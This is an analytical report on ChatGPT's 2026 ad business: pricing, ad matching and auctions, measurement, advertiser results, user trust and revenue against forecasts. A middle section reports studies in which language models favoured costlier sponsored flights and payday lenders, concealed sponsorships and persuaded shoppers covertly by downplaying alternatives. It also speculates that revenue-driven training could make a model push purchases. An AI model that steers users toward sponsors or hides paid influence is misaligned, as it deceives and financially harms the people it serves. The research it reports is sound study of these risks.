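The fall from $60 to about $25 shows that OpenAI could not sell as many ads as it wanted at the launch price, not that advertisers were losing interest. OpenAI had set the $60 price before anyone knew how the ads would perform. In the spring, Digiday quoted one person as saying that neither advertisers nor OpenAI yet knew what a ChatGPT user was worth.

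Average prices also fall when a seller adds small businesses or launches in countries where ads are cheaper. These changes may well explain some of the later drops, but they can't explain the early one, because OpenAI launched its first ads abroad only on 16 April and opened Ads Manager in May.

The supply of ads was growing at the same time. In late March OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers, and its ads had reached fewer than a fifth of eligible users, according to The Next Web (2026). A seller that is about to show several times as many ads usually has to accept a lower price for each. Total demand clearly grew too. OpenAI's annualized ad revenue rose tenfold between late March and the end of August, so if the average price was no higher in August, advertisers were buying at least ten times as many showings.

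Advertiser demand did not grow as fast as the available space. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported further price cuts. On 2 November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two companies whose software lets advertisers buy space across many websites. Some of ChatGPT's empty space will never sell, but more bidders would help sell space in conversations about things people buy. OpenAI would have had little need for outside help if it already had plenty of bidders.

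MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also tested having several advertisers share one placement, so it can sell more ads without interrupting users more often. If this succeeds, the price of each ad could fall again while revenue per conversation rises. OpenAI's forecast of 4.1 cents per query in 2030 requires higher revenue per conversation, so the CPM alone is a poor guide to whether the company is on track to meet it.

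### How an ad reaches a user

OpenAI described its ad system in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the steps, which run while ChatGPT writes its answer.

The system first has to work out what the user wants, and the latest message may not be enough. For example, a user might ask how deep to set fence posts, mention that the neighbours overlook the patio, and then ask, "What would last longest?" The last question doesn't mention a fence. OpenAI therefore uses a custom language model to interpret intent across several turns, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

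Software looks for suitable ads by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so an ad for cedar panels can match a conversation about garden privacy even if they share no words. An index lets the software find close matches without comparing the conversation with every ad. A language model also suggests ads based on the conversation.

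Advertisers have limited control over this stage. They can write "context hints" describing the topics or conversations where their product might be relevant, but OpenAI doesn't treat these as exact keywords or guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. On Google, by contrast, an advertiser can bid on specific words, such as "cedar fence panel".

The candidates then go through several checks. Some estimate whether the ad is relevant and whether the user is likely to engage with it. Others apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, remove duplicates, and hold back ads that have used up their budget or are spending it too quickly. OpenAI's policy is to keep ads away from sensitive conversations and those that brands would want to avoid. Some advertisers can also list phrases they don't want their ads to appear near.

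The remaining ads enter an auction, which sets the placement and price without input from the language model. OpenAI calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It has not published the formula, but such auctions usually rank ads by bid multiplied by relevance score and charge the winner just enough to beat the runner-up. If one fence supplier bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a score of 0.9, their totals are 2.0 and 2.7, so the second wins despite its lower bid. It pays 2.0 divided by 0.9, or about $2.22 a click.

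This pricing method makes competition very important to OpenAI. Without competing bids from the first supplier or anyone else, the winner would have paid only whatever minimum price OpenAI sets. Adding advertisers can therefore raise revenue even if none of them outbids the existing ones.

After the auction, the system can still suppress an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display. Otherwise the ad appears below the answer with the advertiser's name, logo, headline, description and usually a picture. A separate model writes a neutral introduction, so the advertiser does not control every word in the sponsored space.

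In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as chatbots that people can talk to after clicking the sponsoring business's ad. The format resembles the January mock-up in which a user asks about desert cottages.

### The data behind the match

OpenAI always uses the current conversation to choose ads. If a user has personalization on, OpenAI can also use other information from their ChatGPT account. At launch, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed this information as past chats, memory (the facts ChatGPT keeps about a person between conversations) and the ads a person had hidden or clicked. The rules vary by country.

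According to the help page, matching an ad to the current chat does not count as personalization, a point the January announcement left unclear. Someone who switches personalization off will therefore still see ads about whatever they are discussing, and will lose only the ads based on their history.

Some conversations carried no ads during the test. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* lists temporary chats, logged-out sessions, replies in which ChatGPT had just generated an image, and OpenAI's Atlas browser. At least the limit on image generation seems to have loosened since then. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), which introduced the larger visual ads in October, illustrates them with ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

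OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers doesn't cover the data advertisers send to OpenAI about what people bought. OpenAI uses this data to improve its ads, and over time it could give the company a detailed record of what many users buy after they leave ChatGPT.

### Separate systems for ads and answers

OpenAI says the services, models and code that choose ads are separate from those that write ChatGPT's answers. If the ad system is slow or fails, the answer still appears on time, without an ad. The ad system reads the conversation, but OpenAI says nothing from the auction influences the answer.

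If the system works as OpenAI describes, advertisers can't get a recommendation in an answer by bidding more, because the model that writes the answer doesn't run the auction or have access to the result. This separation would be a useful safeguard, but OpenAI trains both sets of models and could someday train the answering model to steer conversations towards subjects that sell well, without connecting the two systems. The October description gives no sign that OpenAI does this, but users have to rely on the company's word.

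### Counting purchases

An advertiser that pays $2.50 a click needs to know how many clicks led to sales. OpenAI offers two main ways to find out.

The first is a pixel, a piece of code that the advertiser adds to its website. When a customer reaches the order confirmation page, the code runs in the customer's browser and reports the purchase to OpenAI, which tries to match it to an earlier ad. Some browsers block this tracking, and some people delete the files it depends on.

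In the second method, the shop's server bypasses the browser and sends the record of a sale directly to OpenAI through its Conversions API. This takes more work to set up, which is partly why OpenAI brought in companies such as LiveRamp, whose software already handles these reports for other advertising platforms, as Marketing Dive reported in June. According to *ChatGPT Ads' New Measurement Tools Explained* (O'Neil, 2026), by August OpenAI had also added tools for tracking purchases in mobile apps and Automatic Advanced Matching, which is meant to connect more website sales to ads.

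In April, Mobile Dev Memo gave OpenAI six to twelve months to improve its targeting and measurement. OpenAI had the basic tools in four months, but advertisers disagreed about how well the tools worked. In June, AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* quoted Sebastian Bonnet of the agency Impressive, who said they let it make "a real performance case" to clients. In September, AdExchanger's *ChatGPT ads hit a $1 billion run rate* quoted Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, an early advertiser, who called the platform "very rudimentary" and its conversion tracking very limited. Each company had a commercial reason for its view, since Impressive wants clients to buy these campaigns and Lifesight sells measurement software.

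Better tracking would not show whether an ad caused a sale, which is the harder problem. Emarketer's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights* points out that counting clicks works badly when people research, compare and choose products inside the chatbot. If someone saw an ad for fence panels, kept asking ChatGPT about timber, and later bought the panels from a local shop without clicking the ad, the advertiser's report would show the ad as wasted.

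Reports can also overstate the effect of ads. If ChatGPT's answer recommends a shop and the shop's ad appears just below, someone who would have visited the shop anyway may click the ad because it is the nearest link, and the shop then pays for that click.

The best way to separate these cases is a lift test, which withholds the ad from a random group of people. Suppose 500 of 100,000 people who can see an ad buy the product, compared with 450 of 100,000 who can't. The ad caused about 50 sales. If it cost $5,000, each extra sale cost $100, even if the advertiser's dashboard credits the ad with 200 purchases at $25 each. Hila Gil-Dotan, marketing chief of the company that owns the financial comparison site BestMoney, argues for "lift, not last click" in Constantin (2026), *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions*. Nair also wants OpenAI to support outside tools for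 such tests.

Advertisers have asked for reports on the prompts that triggered their ads. Google's advertisers can see many of the searches that led to their clicks and stop paying for the useless ones. OpenAI has no plans to offer an equivalent, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026), and advertisers also can't see the search queries that its system writes from conversations. Withholding these queries protects users, since even a summary of a conversation can be revealing, but it leaves advertisers dependent on OpenAI's software to find and fix bad matches.

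### Results reported by advertisers and sellers

The most favourable results come from companies that profit when more businesses buy ChatGPT ads.

In August OpenAI publicized an unnamed online retailer that had earned $3 in revenue for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. This is a single example chosen by OpenAI, and it doesn't show whether the retailer made a profit. If the retailer keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs, it would make 90 cents for every dollar it spends on ads, and so lose 10 cents. OpenAI also cited a technology partner that found more than 80% of visits from ChatGPT ads came from new customers. That is encouraging for a shop that wants to reach new people, but those visitors may not buy anything.

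Criteo found that visitors from AI chatbots were 1.5 times as likely to buy as those from other referral sources, but it too has an interest in the result, because it sells ChatGPT ads. The figure also seems to cover everyone who arrives from a chatbot, including people who follow ordinary links in an answer. Those people have often just read a recommendation for the shop, so they may be much more willing to buy than people who click an ad.

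DoubleVerify reported that Weight Watchers paid 15.3% less than a benchmark for each new customer it gained through ChatGPT ads. DoubleVerify sells ad measurement and was developing a pilot with OpenAI at the time. The result can't be judged without knowing what the benchmark was. Rijo (2026), in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*, asks whether such results will come with disclosed methods.

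BestMoney's owner gets just over 1% of its finance conversions from ChatGPT ads. The ads can therefore sell financial products, but whether they do so cheaply depends on how much of the company's budget they take. The result would be excellent at half a percent and poor at 3%.

In late August, a few days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, several agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). These posts are weak evidence about the average advertiser, since disappointed buyers are more likely to post and an agency may prefer to blame the platform for a bad campaign. But agencies earn money by running ChatGPT campaigns, so they also had some reason not to complain.

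The best evidence comes from a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. For US traffic, it found that online shops earn $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT ads and $2.45 per visit from Google search ads. The data are sales records from the shops' own analytics, supplied free by the market research company Grips Intelligence, so the results do not depend on what OpenAI or a few selected advertisers chose to report.

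*Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* (Southern, 2026) also reports that most advertisers in the data made no sales from their ChatGPT ad visits. This may be less bad than it sounds, because an advertiser with few visits can make no sales by chance. If one in 100 visitors buys on average, a shop with 30 visits from the ads has a 74% chance of making no sales.

The school's press release, *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money than Google Ads* (2026), makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Its 6.6-fold gap depends on one advertiser, who paid $1.72 for a ChatGPT click when a price of $0.26 would have matched Google's return. The $0.26 implies that a Google click costs these shops about $0.72. If ChatGPT clicks cost the same, Google's ads would still be 2.8 times as good value.

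Shops pay $0.72 a click for Google search ads and earn $2.45 in revenue per visit, or about $3.40 for each dollar spent. The retailer OpenAI chose for its success story earned $3 for each dollar it spent on ChatGPT ads.

The study may understate what ChatGPT ads are worth. It measures revenue per session, so it may miss purchases by people who see an ad and return days later by another route, which is probably more common in a chatbot that people use for research. OpenAI also warns that its ad-review software visits advertisers' pages and that outside analytics may count those visits as paid traffic. Any such visits in the data would lower the average revenue per session. The data end on 22 August, a few weeks after OpenAI introduced bidding aimed at conversions, so most of the visits came from a less developed product.

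These problems could explain part of the gap with Google, but they would explain all of it only if almost two-thirds of the revenue from ChatGPT ads went uncounted. Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, advises advertisers to judge the ads by qualified leads and sales, because both cheap clicks and comparisons with Google can mislead. A shop that follows this advice will keep buying ChatGPT ads if they bring in profitable customers it could not have found elsewhere, even if Google's ads earn more per visit.

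## What ads do to chatbot answers and to users' trust

Ads could change what ChatGPT tells its users, change what they buy, or make them trust it less and leave. Language models will often favour a sponsor when a company instructs them to, and users mostly don't notice. ChatGPT's ads work differently, and there is much less evidence about their effects.

### Tests of models told to favour a sponsor

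In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models help customers book flights. The system prompt, a company's instructions to the model before a conversation, named a few airlines that paid the company commission and encouraged the model to recommend them. The model then chose between two flights, a sponsored one and an unsponsored one, with the sponsored flight costing about twice as much. Because the prompt only encouraged sponsored recommendations, a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying.

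Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another experiment, the customer had already picked an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers, but in about 65% of these cases the models did not disclose that the airline was a sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose it 98% of the time, although it had been one of the better models at recommending the cheaper flight.

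The researchers also asked models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A user in financial trouble then asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, while every other model tested suggested them more than 60% of the time. Claude's result indicates that a model can refuse to promote a harmful product even when prompted to.

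Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and zero. The table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side, but users have to think to ask for one. It also doesn't help someone who needs money and has no list of options to compare. Both OpenAI models named a payday lender in all of their 200 trials.

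The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, three faults in how their software collected and scored the answers each changed a result by tens of percentage points. One fault made the models appear to hide the sponsorship only 3% of the time, when the corrected figure was about 70%.

### Why ChatGPT's ad slot is different

In these tests, the model writing the answer had the sponsors' names and a prompt that favoured them. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's answering model has neither, because a separate system chooses the ad and places it below the answer. The tests show what could happen if OpenAI gave up that separation, or if a travel site built a sponsored chatbot on an OpenAI model. They are not evidence that ChatGPT's current ads bias its answers.

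The tests are more relevant to Sponsored Agents, the chatbots behind some ads. A business that pays for one will presumably want it to favour that business's products, and users may not realize that the chatbot could leave out a cheaper alternative.

Researchers also often test models through an API, which can give different results from the product that consumers use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked chatbots real shopping questions through both APIs and consumer products. For ChatGPT, the two sets of answers shared on average only 12% of their source websites, so studies of how it treats shoppers need to test the consumer product.

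An ad can sway a model even without instructions from a sponsor. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a *Lancet Digital Health* study in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, either alone or with a real, clearly labelled drug ad just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases they went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

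The ads often changed the models' choice among several reasonable treatments but did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs, so a doctor checking the answers for mistakes could easily miss the effect. Only 29.9% of a sample of written answers mentioned the ad.

This could happen without anyone at an AI company intending it, but only if the model reads the ad. If OpenAI's two systems are as separate as it says, the model that writes ChatGPT's answers normally doesn't see ads. A user could still paste an ad into the conversation and ask whether the product is any good. OpenAI kept ads away from health topics during its test, but the same thing might happen with mattresses or insurance.

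### What people choose when a chatbot promotes a product

Tang and colleagues studied ads inside chatbot answers in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), first titled *GenAI Advertising*, well before ChatGPT carried any. They found that asking a model to include ads lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so a chatbot could advertise without becoming noticeably worse at other tasks. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), Tang and Shin report that many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions.

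People are not very good at judging what influenced them, so later researchers measured choices directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

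The detection score in the table combines whether people noticed any bias and whether they could then name the promoted books. The last column shows what happened after the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and let people swap their book for $1.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
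| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and people chose far more sponsored books only when the chatbot argued for them. All five models were about equally persuasive. They praised the sponsored books and played down the others by adding doubts and caveats or giving them short, flat descriptions. Sponsored choices were more closely associated with playing down the alternatives than with the praise. This is hard for a customer to spot because a cautious remark about a book looks like honest advice.

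The labels had surprisingly little effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The people who saw labels also took part at least two weeks after those who didn't. The sessions with labels began on 9 February, the day ads arrived in ChatGPT and the day after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, so these participants may have been unusually alert to advertising in chatbots.

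Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them may work better than a "Sponsored" label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 people in which this disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence. Salvi and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for their own result, that people may understand from a "Sponsored" label that someone paid to promote a book without connecting the payment to the chatbot's arguments for it.

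The experiment probably overstates how easily a chatbot can influence an expensive purchase. Participants were not spending their own money, and in every group more than 60% preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. Someone who cares that little about a book has little reason to resist a recommendation. Participants kept the books the chatbot had persuaded them to choose about as often as other books, but for the same reason, this is only weak evidence that they approved of those choices.

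The neutral chatbot is the closest match to what OpenAI sells, although ChatGPT's ads are labeled and sit outside the answer. With that chatbot, sponsored books did about 7 points better than chance, compared with 41 points when the chatbot argued for them. That is reassuring for users, but it also means that the most valuable thing OpenAI could sell to advertisers is a chatbot that argues for their products, which it has promised not to sell.

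### Whether ads drive users away

In an Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before ChatGPT first showed ads, 63% of Americans said ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less. Only 36% thought ads would simplify their shopping, according to Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*. The poll surveyed 1,085 adults (eMarketer, *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing*). None of them had seen OpenAI's ad format, and the phrase "ads in AI search results" could easily have made them think of paid recommendations inside an answer.

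A Forrester poll was more encouraging for OpenAI. Of 409 online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, 83% said they would keep using a free chatbot that carried ads, and 6% said they would move to a paid plan. The two polls don't conflict, because people often use free services they don't entirely trust.

The answers also depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. SmarterX's *83% of Professionals Willing to Switch AI Models Due to Ads*, an informal survey of 80 professionals, reports almost the same percentage as Forrester for nearly the opposite view. But it counted people who would "rethink" their use of a tool, which commits them to very little. YouGov's *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms* found that 21% of recent AI users in Britain said they would be open to ads if the tool stayed free. Many of the others would probably put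 up with ads without being "open" to them.

What people say about whether ads would make them leave a chatbot is a poor guide to what they will do. They may threaten to leave but stay out of habit, or change their minds about staying once the ads become more frequent. In Digiday's *As ChatGPT’s growth slows, ads look like the next risky move*, Emarketer's Nate Elliott argues that casual users could switch to Gemini or Claude tomorrow and hardly notice the difference.

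OpenAI has reported steady trust and few dismissed ads. These measurements come from people who have seen the product, which is an advantage over the polls, but they can also mislead. Most people who dislike an ad ignore it rather than dismiss it, and people who have stopped using ChatGPT no longer see ads to dismiss. An average trust score can also hide a change among the people who see ads. In late March the ads had reached fewer than a fifth of eligible users, so a score for all users then would mostly have measured people who had seen none.

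Ads were still rare in the first large audit of ChatGPT ads. Emma Lurie and three other researchers set up 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, or fewer than three per hundred, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers chose the prompts, so this is not the rate that ordinary users see. Still, at the launch price, OpenAI's 2030 forecast would require about two ads for every three answers. We can infer little about how users would react to that many ads from their tolerance of an occasional one.

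The same audit found that accounts simulating people with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, regardless of race. If that holds for real users, the people least able to afford an ad-free plan will see the most ads.

ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users by September, which rules out a mass departure, but the total would probably have grown without ads as well. OpenAI could easily run a better test by withholding ads from a random group of eligible users for a year and comparing how often they and the users who were shown ads came back. The result would be more informative than a poll or a count of dismissed ads.

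Users can also keep using a chatbot but share less with it. In May, 52% of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said ads would change how they used memory and personalization, according to Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*. That group includes 25% who would keep memory on but opt out of ad targeting. OpenAI could still match ads to the current conversation, but it would lose some of the information it needs to improve its targeting, and its forecast depends on that improvement.

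### How ad revenue could change the product

Before Google sold any ads, Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", a line quoted in Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence*. Hitzig and Anthropic have similar worries about chatbots. The bias could develop even if no advertiser paid to change an answer.

Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two versions of ChatGPT. When a user asks how to stop a draught from a window, one version explains how to seal the gap. The other gives the same explanation, then asks whether the user has considered replacing the window. The second version leads to more conversations about new windows, where window companies will pay to advertise. If OpenAI counts ad revenue when it compares the versions, the second has an advantage, even though the ad system didn't change the answer.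 Hundreds of small decisions like this could make ChatGPT much more commercial without anyone planning it.

Training could have the same effect. Developers train a model to produce more of the answers that score well on some measure. If that measure rewards long conversations, the model may learn to prolong them, and if it rewards purchases, the model may learn to bring up things to buy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how a shopping agent could steer people by choosing which questions to ask. It uses simulated shoppers, so it doesn't measure how strongly real people would respond.

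OpenAI also has reasons to resist this. Subscribers and business customers want a chatbot that solves their problem quickly, and a user who leaves in annoyance brings in no more revenue. Brockman reportedly told employees to prioritize the present value of future revenue. That gives staff a reason to care about ad sales, but also a reason to keep users, because OpenAI loses years of revenue when someone quits.

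An outside researcher could look for the change by asking ChatGPT the same questions every few months and counting how often it mentions products, suggests a purchase or adds a question that keeps the conversation going. Comparing the answers that free users and subscribers get might miss the effect, because a change made in training would reach everyone who uses the same model.

In the shopping audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT expressed a preference of its own, such as what it would buy, in 79% of responses when it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. This doesn't show that ads made ChatGPT pushier, because Google sells ads beside AI Overviews, which had the lowest rate. The difference may just be one of style. A steady rise in ChatGPT's rate from this baseline would give more reason to suspect ads, although new models change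 for many reasons.

Internal records would be much stronger evidence. They could show which measures OpenAI uses to train its models, whether it considers ad revenue when deciding which version to release, and whether it has ever rejected a profitable version because the answers were worse.

OpenAI has promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, which addresses part of the problem. It has also promised that ads do not influence answers, but this rules out the window example only if "ads" includes the prospect of selling more of them. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising to keep ad revenue out of the measures it uses to train and select its models, and by letting an outside auditor verify that it does.

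### The state investigation

State officials may get to see some of OpenAI's records on advertising, user data and protections for minors. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating the company, and New York had subpoenaed those records, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

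The investigation also covers how OpenAI handles sensitive health data, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in *State Attorneys General Launch Investigation Into OpenAI* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI's rule against ads near health topics does not by itself determine what the company may later do with a health conversation, such as using it to choose an ad in a chat about something else.

A subpoena requests information and does not mean that OpenAI broke the law. But consumer protection law generally forbids companies from deceiving customers about their products, so OpenAI's advertising principles could have legal force even though the company wrote them itself. If its records contradict what it told users about ads, the states could have a case without proving that any particular answer was biased.

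## Advertising revenue against the forecast, February to December 2026

OpenAI will probably finish 2026 with less than a third of the $2.5 billion in ad revenue it forecast for the year. OpenAI has not published a total, so the estimate below relies on four run rates the company has disclosed since the US ad test began on 9 February.

### From $100 million to $3 billion

The ChatGPT ads pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue in late March. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads pilot hits $100M annualized run rate* (2026), dated 27 March, also reports that OpenAI planned to open self-serve buying in April. OpenAI opened it in May. On 31 August, OpenAI announced that annualized revenue had reached $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, or by about 27 August.

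Friar, the finance chief, gave the two latest figures at an industry event in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), she said annualized advertising revenue was $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November).

| Date in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Equivalent per month |
|---|---|---|
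| Late March | $100 million | $8.3 million |
| End of August | $1 billion | $83 million |
| Late November, before the holidays | $2 billion | $167 million |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | $250 million |

After August, the run rate grew more slowly in percentage terms but faster in dollars. It rose by about 56% a month, or roughly $170 million, between late March and the end of August, and by about 26% a month, or more than $330 million, from then until late November.

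Most of the growth seems to have come from new advertisers. In March, about 600 advertisers were each spending at an average rate of roughly $167,000 a year. By late October, 100,000 had run campaigns at some point. If that many were active a month later, their average spending rate was $20,000 a year.

The $3 billion figure deserves the least weight. Friar linked it to the shopping spike, and EconoTimes cautions that the higher pace may have been a holiday peak. She spoke within days of Cyber Monday, so the figure probably extrapolates a full year from a few days of sales. A $2 billion run rate is about $5.5 million a day, and a $3 billion run rate is about $8.2 million. If the higher pace lasted only the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, it brought in about $14 million extra.

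### An estimate of 2026 revenue

This estimate of calendar-year revenue assumes that the monthly pace grew by a steady percentage between disclosed figures. The average pace over each period is then the increase divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final pace to the starting pace. From September to November, for example, the pace rose from $83.3 million to $166.7 million a month. Dividing the $83.3 million increase by ln 2 (0.693) gives an average of $120 million a month, or $361 million over three months.

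Steady percentage growth can't start from zero, so the first row of the table is calculated as if the pace rose in a straight line. The last row gives a range because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the holiday increase will last through December.

| Period in 2026 | Monthly pace at start and end | Average per month | Months | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to late March | $0 to $8.3 million | $4.2 million | 1.5 | $6 million |
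| Late March to end of August | $8.3 million to $83.3 million | $32.6 million | 5.2 | $169 million |
| September to November | $83.3 million to $166.7 million | $120 million | 3 | $361 million |
| December | $167 million to $250 million | $167 million to $250 million | 1 | $167 million to $250 million |
| Total | | | | $703 million to $786 million |

The estimate for the year is therefore $0.7 billion to $0.8 billion, or 28% to 31% of the forecast.

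Different assumptions would raise the total somewhat. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) estimates that OpenAI earned about $330 million in the first eight months of 2026, nearly twice the $175 million in the table. Digiday appears to have assumed that monthly revenue rose in a straight line from zero, but there were no ads in January, and revenue was still running at only $8.3 million a month in late March. Assuming a straight line from late March to August gives a more defensible estimate of about $245 million for the period.

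Even under very generous assumptions, OpenAI would earn less than half the forecast. Digiday's $330 million, plus $250 million for September and October together and $250 million each for November and December, would total about $1.1 billion.

### Why a $3 billion run rate can miss a $2.5 billion target

Friar could truthfully tell an audience in December that ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, even though OpenAI was certain to miss its $2.5 billion target for 2026, because the target covers the whole year, including January, when there were no ads, and spring, when they earned very little. By the estimate above, about three-quarters of the year's ad revenue came in the last four months.

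When the forecast leaked in April, OpenAI needed to average about $278 million a month to earn the targeted $2.5 billion in the remaining nine months of 2026. That was 33 times its pace in late March. Its Cyber Monday pace of $250 million a month was still below the required average.

By the end of August, the required pace had risen further. Digiday calculated that OpenAI would have to average more than $541 million a month for the rest of the year and finish it with a run rate of roughly $12 billion. The headline of EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) nonetheless said the milestone put the 2026 target "within closer reach". In the same article, EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott praised the "amazing speed" of OpenAI's growth but called the target "all but impossible", an assessment that later figures support.

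Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI gave ads less attention than other products. The Information wrote in October that the ad business had at times "seemed like an afterthought" in 2026, while OpenAI competed with Anthropic for software developers. In March, according to The Daily Upside, executives had pulled back on "side quests" to focus on business customers and coding tools. By October OpenAI was hiring from Meta and releasing new ad products quickly.

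A later start than planned explains only part of the shortfall. When revenue is growing this fast, a delay greatly reduces the first-year total. But if OpenAI had reached every milestone two months earlier and then kept growing at its autumn rate through the end of December, it would still have earned only about $1.3 billion in 2026, half of what it forecast.

The shortfall looks less severe when measured as a delay. If the run rate keeps rising by the same dollar amount each month as it did in the autumn, OpenAI's ad revenue over a twelve-month period will first reach $2.5 billion around the middle of 2027, six to eight months later than forecast.

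### What 2027 would require

OpenAI forecast $11 billion in ad revenue for 2027, an average of $917 million a month. That is 5.5 times its pace before the holidays and 3.7 times its pace after Cyber Monday. If monthly revenue is below that average in January, it will have to be far above it by December.

The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow each month from three possible starting points.

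| Run rate at the start of 2027 | Average needed, as a multiple of the starting pace | Steady monthly growth needed | Run rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 5.5 | 26% | $33 billion |
| $2.5 billion | 4.4 | 23% | $30 billion |
| $3 billion | 3.7 | 20% | $27 billion |

OpenAI's advertising revenue grew 26% a month between the end of August and late November, so the target isn't absurd. To meet it, OpenAI would have to sustain that rate for another twelve months, even though its monthly growth rate had already halved since the summer. Revenue may well fall at the start of the new year, after the Christmas rush.

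In each row of the table, OpenAI would end 2027 with a run rate above the $25 billion it forecast for the whole of 2028. The original plan had ad revenue growing 4.4-fold in 2027, but OpenAI now needs growth of around 14- to 16-fold from its estimated 2026 total. Some of that increase reflects a short first year, in which ads ran for less than eleven months and mostly in a few countries. The late-2026 pace is a fairer baseline, though the growth required from it is still demanding.

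If the run rate instead kept rising by about $330 million a month, as it did in the autumn, ad revenue would be $4 billion to $5 billion in 2027. That would be exceptionally high for an ad business in its second year, but less than half the forecast.

If each advertiser spent $20,000, OpenAI would need 550,000 of them active throughout 2027 to meet the target, more than five times as many as had ever run a campaign by late October. Fewer would be enough if each spent more, which depends on whether the ads earn back their cost.

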